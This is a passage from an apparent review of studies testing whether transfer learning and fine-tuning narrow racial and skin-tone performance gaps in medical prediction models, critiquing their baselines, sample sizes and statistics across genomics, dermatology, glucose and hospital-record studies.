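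This baseline describes a model that nobody would use. A developer can choose pooled or separate training, and for African Americans pooled training was clearly better on average. Averaging the two lowers the starting point and makes the improvement look larger. The mean scores show by how much:

| Baseline | European American | African American before | African American after | Gap before | Gap after |
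|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of pooled and separate | 0.72 | 0.625 | 0.69 | 0.095 | 0.03 |
| Pooled only | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

On Gao and Cui's baseline, transfer learning closes about two thirds of the gap. Against pooled training, it closes one third.

The definition also affects the count of 125. Since the European American average is the same before and after, the gap shrinks whenever transfer learning scores above the midpoint between pooled and separate training for African Americans. Suppose a task matches the means, with 0.67 from pooled training and 0.58 from separate training. A transfer model that scored 0.64 would count as reducing the gap because the midpoint is 0.625, even though the pooled model would be better for African American patients. So the 125 may include tasks in which transfer learning was worse than pooled training. Gao and Cui compared the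 two directly across all 224 tasks and found a statistically significant advantage for transfer learning (p = 0.00007), but it was only 0.02 in mean AUROC.

The gap also depends on which model a clinic uses for European Americans. If it kept the pooled model for them, the gap would be 0.04. If it used the model trained only on European Americans, which ordinary fine-tuning starts from, their mean score would be 0.71 and the gap would be 0.02. But half of the fall from 0.06 to 0.02 would then come from worse predictions for European Americans.

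### Was it a fair comparison?

Even the gain of 0.02 over pooled training may be too generous, because transfer learning had two advantages.

Part of the gain may come from choosing the best of three methods, because every measured AUROC includes some random error and the highest score is likely to be an overestimate. If the three methods were equally good and each score had an independent random error of about 0.02, the highest score would be about 0.017 too high on average, which is nearly the whole gain. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the methods were tested on the same patients and their errors tend to go in the same direction. A fairer design would choose the method on one set of patients and report its score on another, or would also allow a choice among three versions of pooled training.

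Transfer learning's other advantage was more training data. Pooled training used two thirds of the patients from each group and kept the rest for testing. Transfer learning used two thirds of the African Americans but all of the European Americans. In a task with 218 European Americans and 43 African Americans, the pooled network would learn from about 145 European Americans and 29 African Americans, and the transfer network from 218 and 29. Using the extra patients was legitimate, because the test patients were all African American and the network had not seen their outcomes. But a developer could have trained the pooled network on the extra European Americans too, and it might then have done better.

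However, Gao and Cui kept only tasks in which pooled training scored above 0.65, probably including some that did so by chance. This selection may have inflated pooled training's scores, though mostly for European Americans, whose results largely determine the combined score.

The small number of African American patients limits how reliable these scores can be. In a task with the minimum of five such patients per outcome, each third of the data has at most two per outcome, so each AUROC is based on at most four pairs of patients. The 20 repeated splits all use the same ten patients. The 224 tasks also share patients, because Gao and Cui made many of them by changing the event or the number of years for the same cancer. The p-value is calculated as if the tasks were independent, so it makes the result look more certain than it is.

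Fine-tuning's advantage over separate training is much more convincing because it averages 0.11, several times what the choice among three methods could plausibly add. Someone with only a few dozen patients from a group would almost certainly do better starting from a model trained on more people. It is less clear from this study whether fine-tuning that model beats training one model on all groups together.

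### Four artificial datasets

Gao and Cui also investigated why the gaps arose. This is hard to determine from real data, because African American patients in the cancer collection are fewer and their tumours may also behave differently. Gao and Cui therefore simulated patients and varied the two factors separately.

Each simulated patient has 200 measurements. Every measurement pushes the patient towards a good or a bad outcome, all with the same strength, and the outcome is good if the total exceeds a threshold. In the datasets where the groups differ, 74 measurements push in opposite directions in the two groups, and 20 have different typical levels. In the other datasets, every measurement works the same way in both groups. The last two columns show whether each kind of training produced a gap in AUROC.

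| Dataset | Patients in each group | Do the groups differ? | Gap from pooled training | Gap from separate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 and 43 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 218 and 43 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | 260 and 260 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | 260 and 260 | No | No | No |

Pooled training produced a gap only when the smaller group also differed from the larger one, while separate training produced a gap whenever one group was smaller, whether or not the groups differed. Transfer learning reduced both gaps in dataset 1, which imitates a real task.

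This supports the explanation that fine-tuning helps by combining a large group's data with a small group's own pattern. However, the absence of a gap in dataset 3 doesn't show that the predictions are good, because a pooled network that compromises between two equal groups may predict equally badly for both. The simulation also raises the smaller group from 43 patients to 260, which changes both the balance and the total amount of data. Using 130 patients in each group would have kept the total almost constant.

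The figure of 74 conflicting measurements is also uncertain. Gao and Cui took it from regressions on a real task with 43 African American patients. They classed each coefficient as above or below its group's median and counted the measurements on which the two groups differed. Two unrelated sets of coefficients would differ on about 100 of 200 measurements, and noise in the estimates pushes the count towards 100. The groups may therefore be more alike than the simulation assumes, in which case pooled training would do better and fine-tuning would have less to correct.

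Gao and Cui conclude from these results that equal amounts of data would eliminate the gaps, even if the groups differ. That holds for the causes they simulated, but they did not simulate label bias or groups that are inherently harder to predict. They regard algorithms as a partial remedy and think the ultimate solution is to recruit more minority patients into clinical studies.

### Fine-tuning for several groups at once

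Gao and Cui mostly tested one minority group. They saw the same pattern in two added tasks, one on stomach cancer in East Asian American patients and one from a separate collection of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Toseef, Li and Wong (2022), in *Reducing healthcare disparities using multiple multiethnic data distributions*, used the same two collections and covered 33 types of cancer. They used several ethnic groups as the target of transfer learning, whereas earlier work had used one.

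Combining minority groups gives a larger dataset for fine-tuning. African American, East Asian American and Native American patients together make up 18.9 percent of patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, about twice the share of African Americans alone. But fine-tuning on the combined data has the same problem as pooled training, on a smaller scale. African Americans outnumber Native Americans by more than two to one, so if the groups differ, the model will mostly adapt to African Americans.

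Toseef and colleagues describe the performance of transfer learning as promising compared with the earlier baseline. Their summary of the results does not report the gap between groups. The study provides some evidence that transfer learning works beyond a single pair of groups, but little evidence about whether it narrows the gap between groups.

### Predicting disease from DNA

*Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries* (2024), from the same laboratory as the cancer study, is a stronger test with far more patients. Its minority groups range from 1,503 African Americans in the Alzheimer's data to 3,248 in the prostate cancer data. The corresponding European groups have 5,011 and 48,213 people.

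For lung cancer, the network's inputs are 500 genetic variants, age, sex and smoking status. For Alzheimer's disease, they are 22 variants, sex and the person's version of APOE, a gene with a large effect on risk. The researchers trained the network on 80 percent of the people, tuned it on 10 percent and tested it on the remaining 10 percent. They used only one transfer method this time, ordinary fine-tuning, so picking the best of three methods can't have inflated the results.

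The table shows AUROC for the neural networks. Both gaps use the pooled model's score for Europeans, and some values differ from the published ones by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Disease and smaller group | European, pooled | Smaller group, pooled | Smaller group, separate | Smaller group, fine-tuned | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, East Asian | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
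| Prostate cancer, African American | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Alzheimer's, Latin American | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Alzheimer's, African American | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning beat both alternatives for every group, with gains of 0.03 to 0.07 over the better alternative. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the gap between groups for prostate cancer but left more than half of it in the other three cases. The Alzheimer's model went from almost useless to slightly useful for African Americans.

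The researchers call this a Pareto improvement (a change that benefits some people and harms nobody) because Europeans keep their own model. A hospital that currently uses a pooled model would have to switch Europeans to the European model, but the AUROC for Europeans would fall by at most 0.01.

Some of what the networks learned during fine-tuning may be unrelated to ancestry. The Alzheimer's data come from two sources, including a study of Caribbean Hispanics with familial and sporadic forms of the disease. If most of the Latin American participants came from that study, fine-tuning would also adapt the network to how the study recruited and diagnosed people. The resulting gains might not carry over to Latin American patients outside the study.

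### Do only neural networks benefit?

In the same study, the researchers also fine-tuned logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each input a weight and adds up the results. This mostly failed to improve on pooled regression, with AUROC for the smaller groups changing by between −0.03 and +0.02. The researchers argue that linear models can't represent complex patterns well enough to transfer them between populations.

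Their own simulations cast doubt on that explanation. They simulated 10,000 Europeans and 2,000 people from each of four other populations. Disease status depended on a weighted sum of 500 variants plus random noise, a kind of pattern that logistic regression is well suited to. Fine-tuned regression still did badly. For one simulated East Asian population, it had an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.56 for the unadjusted European regression and 0.59 for a regression trained only on East Asians. The way they fine-tuned the regression is a more likely cause.

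In the simulations, fine-tuning neural networks helped more when the variants' effects differed more between Europeans and the other population. When the correlation between the effects in the two groups was 0.80, fine-tuning raised AUROC over pooled training by 0.01 or 0.02, depending on how heritable the disease was. When the correlation was 0.36, it raised AUROC by 0.05 or 0.06. Pooled training already works when groups are similar, so there is little for fine-tuning to correct.

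Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic prediction for underrepresented populations through transfer learning*, give another reason to think that linear models can benefit. Their method estimates a variant's effect in the smaller population as

β = ωb + δ

where b is the variant's effect in Europeans, ω is a number that scales all the European effects up or down, and δ is a correction for that variant. If a variant has an effect of 0.10 in Europeans, ω is 0.7 and δ is −0.02, its estimated effect in the smaller population is 0.05. The model assumes that most corrections are small, so it departs from the scaled European effect only as far as the data justify.

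Zhu and colleagues applied this to ten traits and diseases. For most traits, their UK Biobank data included around 7,000 people of African ancestry and 1,400 Chinese people, compared with more than 400,000 Europeans. Prediction improved in the smaller groups. In their simulations, it improved more when the populations were more alike. This is consistent with the neural network results because the two studies made different comparisons. Zhu and colleagues measured how much the European data added, and data from a more similar population add more. The neural network study compared fine-tuning with pooled training, which had already used those data.

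### One model for everyone or one for each group

The studies so far use pooled training as the baseline. Elgart, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Non-linear machine learning models incorporating SNPs and PRS improve polygenic prediction*, tested it on more balanced data. Their training set had 14,142 White, 7,601 Black (26 percent) and 7,320 Hispanic or Latino participants from eight US studies. They predicted nine traits, including height, blood pressure and cholesterol, with a model that combines a polygenic score with many small decision trees. They trained one version on all participants and one on each group, without fine-tuning, and tested every version on 5,009 other people.

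For Black participants, the pooled model performed better than the model trained only on Black participants for all nine traits. It performed worse than the group's own model on three traits for Hispanic or Latino participants and on six for White participants, although the differences between pooled and group-specific models were generally small.

With this much data from each group, training on everyone together improved predictions for the group that had the worst ones. Predictions for White participants became slightly worse, but a hospital could avoid this by keeping the White-only model for them. Like fine-tuning, this arrangement lets one group benefit from the others' data without making predictions worse for anyone. A study of fine-tuning therefore needs to compare it with a well-built pooled model, because a model trained on the minority group alone is too easy to beat.

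Even with pooling, the model usually explained between 1.3 and 2.1 times as much of the variation in White participants as in Black participants, depending on the trait. Elgart and colleagues suspect this is partly because the variants were chosen using earlier genetic studies with mostly White participants. Adding the decision trees to the polygenic score improved prediction overall, but it helped White and Hispanic participants more than Black participants, so it probably widened the gap for some traits.

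### New methods for polygenic scores

Work from 2026 mostly confirms that adapting a European score improves it modestly. *PRANA* (Levi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing score and trains a neural network to adjust it using data from a few thousand people in the target population. In tests on seven traits in South Asian, East Asian and Ashkenazi Jewish populations, this made the score 5 to 20 percent more predictive in most cases and usually outperformed methods that combine scores from several populations.

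A relative gain of that size leaves most of a large gap in place. If a score is 40 percent as accurate in another population as in Europeans, a 20 percent improvement raises that to 48 percent. Levi and colleagues did not test people of African ancestry, for whom European scores lose the most accuracy.

Other researchers get gains without fine-tuning. *Multiple instance fine-mapping* (2026) describes a neural network that picks out the variants most likely to cause a trait, in the hope that causes carry over between populations better than markers do. Across 20 traits and five ancestries, scores built this way explained an average of 4.2 percent of the variation, compared with 4.0 percent for the next best methods. *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* (Momin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on five traits. For height and body mass index, the best were GBLUP, which predicts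 a person's trait from those of genetically similar people, and PRS-CSx, which estimates variants' effects from several populations at once. Both statistical methods predate the current neural networks, so it isn't settled whether neural networks outperform older tools.

The review *Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations* (2026) gives a reasonable explanation of why results vary. Using information from a larger group works best when a trait has much the same genetic basis in both populations, and less well when many effects are specific to one ancestry or the correlations between neighbouring variants differ sharply.

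The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases* (2026) reports how models trained on Europeans in UK Biobank performed, without adjustment, on 3,143 African and 4,243 Caribbean participants. Several of the neural networks had an AUROC close to 0.5 for type 2 diabetes, about the same as chance, while two other models still gave useful predictions. Fine-tuning a network that performs at chance in a new group may amount to little more than training from scratch. The researchers could test only diabetes, because no other disease had more than 500 cases in both groups.

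### Doing without ancestry groups

All the fine-tuning studies above sort people into groups, so a person who falls between two groups gets a model meant for one of them. Li and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Discrete Ancestry Groups*, use neither groups nor fine-tuning. Their study uses data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, as did the 2020 cancer study that Cui co-wrote.

Li and Cui use TabPFN, a foundation model for tables of data that was trained on many artificial prediction problems to infer patterns from examples. To make a prediction, it takes in data on the new patient and on a set of patients with known outcomes, without changing its weights. Li and Cui choose those example patients separately for each new patient. They start with the 100 patients whose DNA is most similar, regardless of group, then add patients who are genetically more distant but whose tumour measurements resemble those of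 the first 100.

Li and Cui prove that the best possible model using a person's exact position on the genetic continuum makes no more errors than the best possible model using only the person's group. This is unsurprising, since the position includes all the information in the group label. They note that the result guarantees nothing about a real model trained on limited data, where closer matches leave fewer examples to learn from.

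Their experiments show how much that trade-off matters. They predicted two-year outcomes for breast, kidney and uterine cancer in 18 tasks and tested on patients of African ancestry. The full method had the highest mean AUROC in 10 tasks, compared with 6 for TabPFN given all the available patients of African ancestry and no others, and 2 for using only the 100 nearest patients. The full method also beat each of three conventional models trained on patients of African ancestry in at least 9 tasks. Those models were not trained on the White patients whose data the full method could use, so part of its advantage may come from having more data.

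Li and Cui did not compare their method with a fine-tuned network, the natural comparison because it also uses data from White patients. They also report AUROC only for patients of African ancestry. Their experiments therefore do not test whether the method serves these patients better than fine-tuning does, or whether it narrows the gap with White patients.

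## Evidence for fine-tuning from images and health records

The genetic studies had well over a thousand people from each smaller group, but medical photographs of under-represented patients are scarcer. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) make the clearest claim that fine-tuning closes a gap in imaging, in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. They tested three existing skin cancer models on an image collection with only 48 cancers on dark skin, then fine-tuned two of them.

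### 656 photographs of skin lesions

Daneshjou and colleagues searched Stanford's clinic records for lesions that doctors had photographed and biopsied between 2010 and 2020. A biopsy shows whether a lesion is cancer, so the labels don't depend on how anyone reads the photograph. The resulting collection, Diverse Dermatology Images, has 656 photographs.

The researchers grouped patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale from I (palest) to VI (darkest), rather than by ethnicity. They began their search for dark-skinned patients with people who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or Latino, but the light-skinned patients could be of any race. A 2026 review, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, notes that the scale was not created as a general measure of skin tone and that later researchers have questioned its validity and repeatability.

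The researchers tried to match each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI) with one on light skin (types I and II) that had the same diagnosis and came from a patient of the same sex and similar age. When they found no match, they accepted a lesion from a similar category. The two groups had almost equal numbers of cancers, but the kinds of cancer differed a great deal.

| Skin type | Benign lesions | Cancers | Cancers of an uncommon kind |
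|---|---|---|---|
| I–II (light) | 159 | 49 | 7 |
| III–IV | 167 | 74 | 9 |
| V–VI (dark) | 159 | 48 | 32 |

All three models had performed well on their developers' own test images. ModelDerm, which was trained on images of White and Asian patients, had a reported AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94. DeepDerm and HAM 10000, a model named after its training images, were trained on images of mostly White patients and had reported AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.92. On the Stanford photographs, AUROC was 0.65 for ModelDerm, 0.56 for DeepDerm and 0.67 for HAM 10000, and all three did worse on dark skin than on light. The researchers fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 but not ModelDerm, because they could use it only through a website and had no access to its weights. The table shows AUROC, with the scores of three dermatologists for comparison.

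| | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, fine-tuned | Dark skin, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | – | – |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Dermatologists | 0.75 | 0.62 | – | – |

Fine-tuning closed the gap between light and dark skin in both models. Performance on dark skin rose by 0.24 in one model and 0.20 in the other, while performance on light skin rose by 0.11 and 0.02, respectively. Three other training methods, meant to make DeepDerm perform evenly across image sources, had not closed its gap.

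AUROC does not measure how many cancers a clinic would catch. Before fine-tuning, each model used a threshold carried over from its original data. At these thresholds, DeepDerm found 69 percent of cancers on light skin and 23 percent on dark skin, while HAM 10000 flagged almost nothing on either. Part of DeepDerm's gap arose because it flagged lesions of all kinds far more often on light skin, including 62 percent of benign lesions there and 32 percent of benign lesions on dark skin. The fine-tuned models would need new thresholds before anyone could say how many more cancers they would find.

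### What a test on the same collection can show

The researchers randomly split the photographs into 60 percent for training, 20 percent for deciding when to stop training and 20 percent for testing, with the same proportions of skin types and cancers in each part. They repeated this with 20 random splits and averaged the results. Each training set had about 29 cancers on dark skin, and each test set had about 10.

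The 95 percent confidence interval for DeepDerm on dark skin (0.69 to 0.80) is fairly narrow for so few cancers, but every split reuses the same patients, as in Gao and Cui's study, so a different set of 48 cancers could give a noticeably different result. If some patients contributed several photographs, the split as described could also put photographs of the same patient in both the training and test sets, which would make the test too easy.

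The test rules out the explanation that the original gap arose because photographs of dark skin contain too little information to tell cancers from benign lesions. If that were so, training on them would not have raised DeepDerm from chance to 0.74. The models needed only a small number of examples to learn to use this information.

It is less clear exactly what the models learned from fine-tuning. The training and test photographs came from the same clinics. Staff usually took them with a phone from about six inches away, and every lesion had looked suspicious enough to biopsy. HAM 10000 had been trained only on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lighted magnifier, so fine-tuning also introduced it to ordinary photographs. This can't fully explain its improvement on dark skin, because training on ordinary photographs should have helped with light skin too, where HAM 10000 gained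 only 0.02.

Daneshjou and colleagues also report an unusually high learning rate for fine-tuning. Developers normally lower the rate at this stage, but they give a rate of 0.05, 500 times the 0.0001 they used for the original training, and they let every layer change. If those figures are right, fine-tuning may have overwritten much of what the models had learned. The result would then depend more on the new photographs, and less on the original training, than the term "fine-tuning" suggests.

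### The comparison with dermatologists

Three dermatologists judged from each photograph whether the lesion was benign or malignant. By majority vote, they identified 84 percent of cancers on light skin and 40 percent on dark skin. (The paper's text gives 72 and 59 percent, but its p-value fits the larger difference in its table.) The fine-tuned models performed about as well as the dermatologists on light skin and clearly better on dark skin, where the models' AUROCs were 0.74 and 0.77 and the dermatologists' was 0.62.

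This comparison favours the models. They had just trained on almost 400 biopsied lesions from the same clinics, and the dermatologists had no such practice. The dermatologists also could not examine the patient, ask about the lesion's history or order a biopsy. Their AUROC also comes from three yes-or-no votes, which allow only four scores per lesion. Daneshjou and colleagues make no claim about how well dermatologists perform in general.

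Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) describes a newer study by Anriot and colleagues in which the best model also had a higher balanced accuracy than human readers in telling benign from malignant lesions (0.82 compared with 0.65). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of benign lesions correctly cleared. The most experienced clinicians still had the best sensitivity. According to Dermatology Times, the findings still need to be confirmed in larger and more diverse patient populations.

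The dermatologists' results matter mainly because many skin models learn from labels that dermatologists assign from photographs. If such labels miss 60 percent of the cancers on dark skin, a model fine-tuned on them will learn to miss those cancers too. The Stanford collection avoids this problem because its labels come from biopsies, so its success does not carry over to larger collections labeled from photographs.

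### Skin tone or the mix of diseases

*Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and Stanford, gives a different explanation for why models fail on new patients. The researchers took a model trained on 41,290 cases and tested it on cases that doctors at Stanford had referred to dermatologists online. The model uses up to six photographs and answers to 25 questions about the patient, including estimated skin type, to rank 419 possible conditions. A prediction counts as correct if the right condition is among the top three.

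The model was right in 83 percent of held-out cases from its original sources. At Stanford, it was right in 74 percent of cases photographed at the clinic and 71 percent of those photographed by patients. Its errors had a statistically significant association with the type of condition, but not with age, sex or skin type. Acne, eczema, psoriasis and moles were more common in the training data, while skin infections were more common at Stanford. When the researchers sampled Stanford cases to match the training data's mix of conditions, the unchanged model's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points for clinic photographs and 8 percentage points for patients' photographs.

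They then tried several ways of adapting the model, using at most a fifth of the Stanford cases, and tested each on the rest.

| Change to the model | Clinic photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Rescale its scores to fit Stanford's mix of conditions | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain on the original cases, resampled to fit that mix, and rescale | 78.1% | 78.4% |
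| Retrain with randomly chosen Stanford cases added | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrain with Stanford cases added, mostly of conditions rare in the original data | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Fine-tune only the last layer, with cases chosen in the same way | 84.8% | 83.4% |

For clinic photographs, accuracy depended most on which diseases the additional cases covered. Adding a random selection of Stanford cases raised accuracy by less than two points, while adding a selection that favoured unfamiliar conditions raised it by eleven. The model did better with the right mix of diseases and no Stanford photographs than with a random selection of Stanford photographs.

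Differences in the kinds of cancer in each group may also explain the gaps in the Stanford skin cancer results. Two thirds of the cancers on dark skin were uncommon kinds, compared with one in seven on light skin. A model that could recognise only common cancers would have done worse on dark skin even if skin colour did not affect its predictions. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, ModelDerm's gap disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.68 on light skin and 0.70 on dark. DeepDerm (0.64 on light skin and 0.55 on dark) and HAM 10000 (0.75 and 0.62) still had gaps, although the comparison included only 16 cancers on dark skin.

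So the original gap probably had at least two causes, and fine-tuning on this collection addressed both at once. Each training set included about 19 uncommon cancers on dark skin, so the models learned about both dark skin and uncommon cancers. Fine-tuning on the light-skinned patients alone, or on common diseases alone, would help to separate the two effects. A developer needs photographs of dark skin if skin tone is the problem, but if the problem is unfamiliar diseases, photographs of those diseases on any skin should help, and rescaling the scores may recover part of the loss. The 2026 review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* likewise concludes from the Daneshjou study that demographic balance is not enough and that lesion types and disease prevalence also need attention.

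However, the Google study is weak evidence that skin tone does not matter. Only 63 of its patients had skin of type V or VI, and 53 of those had clinic photographs. Among those 53, the model was right 62 percent of the time (confidence interval 49 to 74 percent), compared with 67 percent for light skin. The study could easily have missed a gap of ten points. It also took its correct answers from dermatologists who looked at the same photographs. If they err more often on dark skin, as the three in the other study did, a model that shares their errors will look more accurate than it is.

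Rikhye and colleagues report that their method of adding cases did not change how evenly the model performed across demographic groups. In their figures for clinic photographs, accuracy rose from 67 to 76 percent on light skin and from 62 to 81 percent on dark skin, which would reverse the gap. For patients' photographs, it rose from 66 to 91 percent on light skin and fell from 75 to 74 percent on dark skin, which would leave accuracy 17 points lower on dark skin, though this result rests on only about ten dark-skinned patients. These figures may also contain an error, because all 22 upper confidence limits for the adapted model are identical to those for dermatologists in another of the paper's tables. The study shows that adapting the model improved its overall accuracy, but the effect on the gap is unclear.

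Differences by skin tone persist across the field. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, found that the average AUROC was 0.07 lower on darker skin than on lighter skin.

### Fine-tuning to one person

A developer can also fine-tune a model to each patient, which removes the need to assign patients to groups. Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions* for 101 White and 104 Black people with type 1 diabetes in the United States. Each wore a sensor that recorded their glucose every 15 minutes for up to 12 weeks. A neural network uses four readings to predict the glucose level an hour later. Such predictions can help set how much insulin a pump delivers.

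For each participant, the researchers trained 11 general models, each on data from 100 other people, with the share of White people rising from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They then fine-tuned each model on all but the last week of the participant's own readings and tested it on that week. The table gives the average error (root mean squared error) in mmol/L. For scale, a normal fasting level is about 5 mmol/L.

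| Training | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Other people, all Black | 2.04 | 2.05 |
| Other people, all White | 2.01 | 2.06 |
| Other people, all White, then fine-tuned to the participant | 2.01 | 2.00 |
| The participant's own readings only | 2.54 | 2.63 |

When the initial training data came only from White participants, fine-tuning removed a gap of 0.05. Predictions improved by 0.06 for Black participants and stayed the same for White participants. These changes are in the ideal direction, but all the differences are tiny. Thomsen and colleagues sorted the predictions by the danger they would pose to a patient and found almost the same distribution for the general and fine-tuned models, so they doubt that the differences matter clinically. In *How a small artificial intelligence tweak could make diabetes care fairer* (Brown, 2025), Thomsen said that errors of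 around 2 mmol/L would not be safe in care anyway.

The statistical evidence is also too weak to conclude that the disparity disappeared. Before fine-tuning, moving from all-Black to all-White training data raised the error by 0.04 more for Black than for White participants (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.08). After fine-tuning, this difference was 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.05), which is not statistically significant. However, the two intervals overlap so much that the effect of fine-tuning on the disparity remains uncertain.

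Personal fine-tuning has its own source of inequality, because it works better for people with more data. Each additional 1,000 readings was associated with a 0.11 lower error. Black participants typically had about 600 fewer usable readings than White participants, or almost a week's worth. At that rate, the missing readings would raise their error by about 0.07, more than the gap that training only on White participants produced. The gap between children and adults was far larger than either of these. The general models' error was 0.48 higher for children, and fine-tuning only reduced this difference to 0.41.

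### Hospital and insurance records

Lee, Wollstein and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Ophthalmic Health Disparities Through Transfer Learning*, applied transfer learning to glaucoma. Their aim, like Gao and Cui's in cancer, was to compensate for the small amount of data on some racial groups. Later work has extended the idea to health records, where groups can be much larger.

*Using Under-Represented Subgroup Fine Tuning to Improve Fairness for Disease Prediction* (Wang, Bone and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuning on predictions of heart disease and, separately, of Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The researchers trained a model on the majority groups, then fine-tuned it for each under-represented subgroup. They found that this worked better in every subgroup, including some very small ones, than other methods for making models fair. This is good evidence for choosing fine-tuning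 over those methods, but it does not show whether the gap with the majority shrank. Majority patients can keep the original model, so their predictions need not get worse.

Researchers can also fine-tune one model for all patients on a more balanced sample. In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 17,883 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital to predict which patients would die. They then froze most of the network, replaced its last layer with a small new network, and trained the new part on equal numbers of patients from each of 30 combinations of ethnicity, sex and insurance. To match the size of the smallest combination, they left out most of their patients at this stage.

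False alarms became rarer. The false positive rate fell from about 31 to 23 percent among patients with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, and from 23 to 18 percent among those with Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. The gap between the two groups shrank from 8 to 5 points, while sensitivity stayed at around 80 percent or higher. The new layer may simply have learned to predict lower risks for everyone, which would reduce false alarms in the same way as a higher decision threshold.

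The average for a whole ethnic group may have hidden large differences within it. After fine-tuning, the model flagged 81 percent of deaths among Black patients, including 17 of 18 among Black women with Medicare but only 2 of 5 among those with private or other insurance. Five deaths are too few to establish a gap. Even with 4,400 test patients, Al Noman and colleagues could not measure sensitivity reliably for many of the combinations of patient characteristics they had balanced.

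In the largest test so far, there was little for fine-tuning to improve. *The Role of Transfer Learning on the Performance of Machine Learning Models*, which Tsang, Cui and colleagues presented in May 2026, covers 1,848,654 Medicare beneficiaries. Yan Cui also co-wrote the 2020 cancer study. The team's neural networks predicted whether a person would be in the top quarter for medication costs or for total healthcare costs. Insurers use such predictions to choose people for programmes that review and manage their medicines.

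The pooled model already had a higher AUROC for Black, Hispanic and Asian beneficiaries than for White ones. Transfer learning raised AUROC for the three minority groups by a further 0.0024 to 0.0069. With an increase of 0.0069, the model would correctly order about 7 more of every 1,000 pairs made up of one person who had the outcome and one who did not. The area under the precision-recall curve rose by 0.0087 to 0.0164. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, improved by 0.0015 to 0.0031.

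Predictions here were worse for White beneficiaries than for other groups, and transfer learning was aimed at the other groups. If White beneficiaries kept the pooled model, their results stayed the same, and the gap grew slightly because the other groups' results improved. This harmed nobody, but researchers who counted only improvements for minority groups would record it as a success for equality.

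Tsang and colleagues conclude that transfer learning adds little in this setting and may be useful only where samples are small. This fits the cancer results, where separate training failed because there were too few patients. Even the smaller groups in a tenth of the Medicare population probably include tens of thousands of people, enough for a pooled network to learn their patterns directly.

Their finding of no racial disparity applies only to cost predictions. Accurate cost predictions can still understate how ill Black patients are, as they did with the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined.

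### What the favourable studies have in common

The best results came from models pretrained on far more data than was used for fine-tuning. Pretraining on HAM 10000 used 10,015 images, and fine-tuning used about 390 more. For the glucose models, pretraining used about 514,000 examples from other people, and fine-tuning used about 4,400 from the participant.

Imbalances in a large pre-training dataset can also carry over to the final model. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compared two foundation models for photographs of the retina. One was pre-trained on data in which 28 percent of people were under 40 and 4 percent were over 70. For the other, the figures were 1.5 percent and 52 percent. The researchers then trained a final layer on each model to detect diabetic eye disease. The two performed about equally well overall, but the model pre-trained on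 younger people had an AUROC 0.073 higher than the other for young patients and 0.047 lower for old ones. If the same holds for ethnicity, training only the final layer could leave much of the original gap in place.

A large starting dataset does not determine whether fine-tuning will narrow a gap. In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, pretraining generally helped women more than men, and the best model went from performing somewhat worse for women than for men to performing somewhat better. *FairTune* (2025) found that fine-tuning a foundation model to estimate heart rate from a light sensor cut errors by up to 80 percent but sometimes widened the gap between the sexes, especially in larger models. Both results concern sex rather than ethnicity, but they are a reason to measure the gap after every adaptation, even when accuracy has risen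 sharply.

The more convincing studies also used labels that did not depend on a doctor's impression or on how much care a patient had received. Daneshjou and colleagues used biopsies, Thomsen and colleagues used later sensor readings, and Al Noman and colleagues used deaths. These labels can still contain errors, since sensors drift and doctors choose whom to biopsy. But they are much less likely than past costs or diagnoses from photographs to build a group's unequal treatment into the model.

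Nearly all the favourable results come from tests on the same source as the fine-tuning data. The skin models were tested on new lesions from the same clinics, the glucose models on another week of data from the same person, and the intensive care model on other patients from the same hospital. Models can perform much worse on data from new sources. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites an international competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0 percent on familiar kinds of images to 58.8 percent on a set that better reflected the variety of clinical practice. *DermAI Clinical Dermatology Acquisition Through Quality Driven Image Collection* (2026) describes a smartphone app used in Brazil to photograph and classify skin lesions. It reports that models trained on public images failed on the project's own, more diverse patients and improved after fine-tuning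 on local data. A hospital that adopts a fine-tuned model may therefore have to fine-tune it again on data from its own patients.

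## The case against relying on more diverse data

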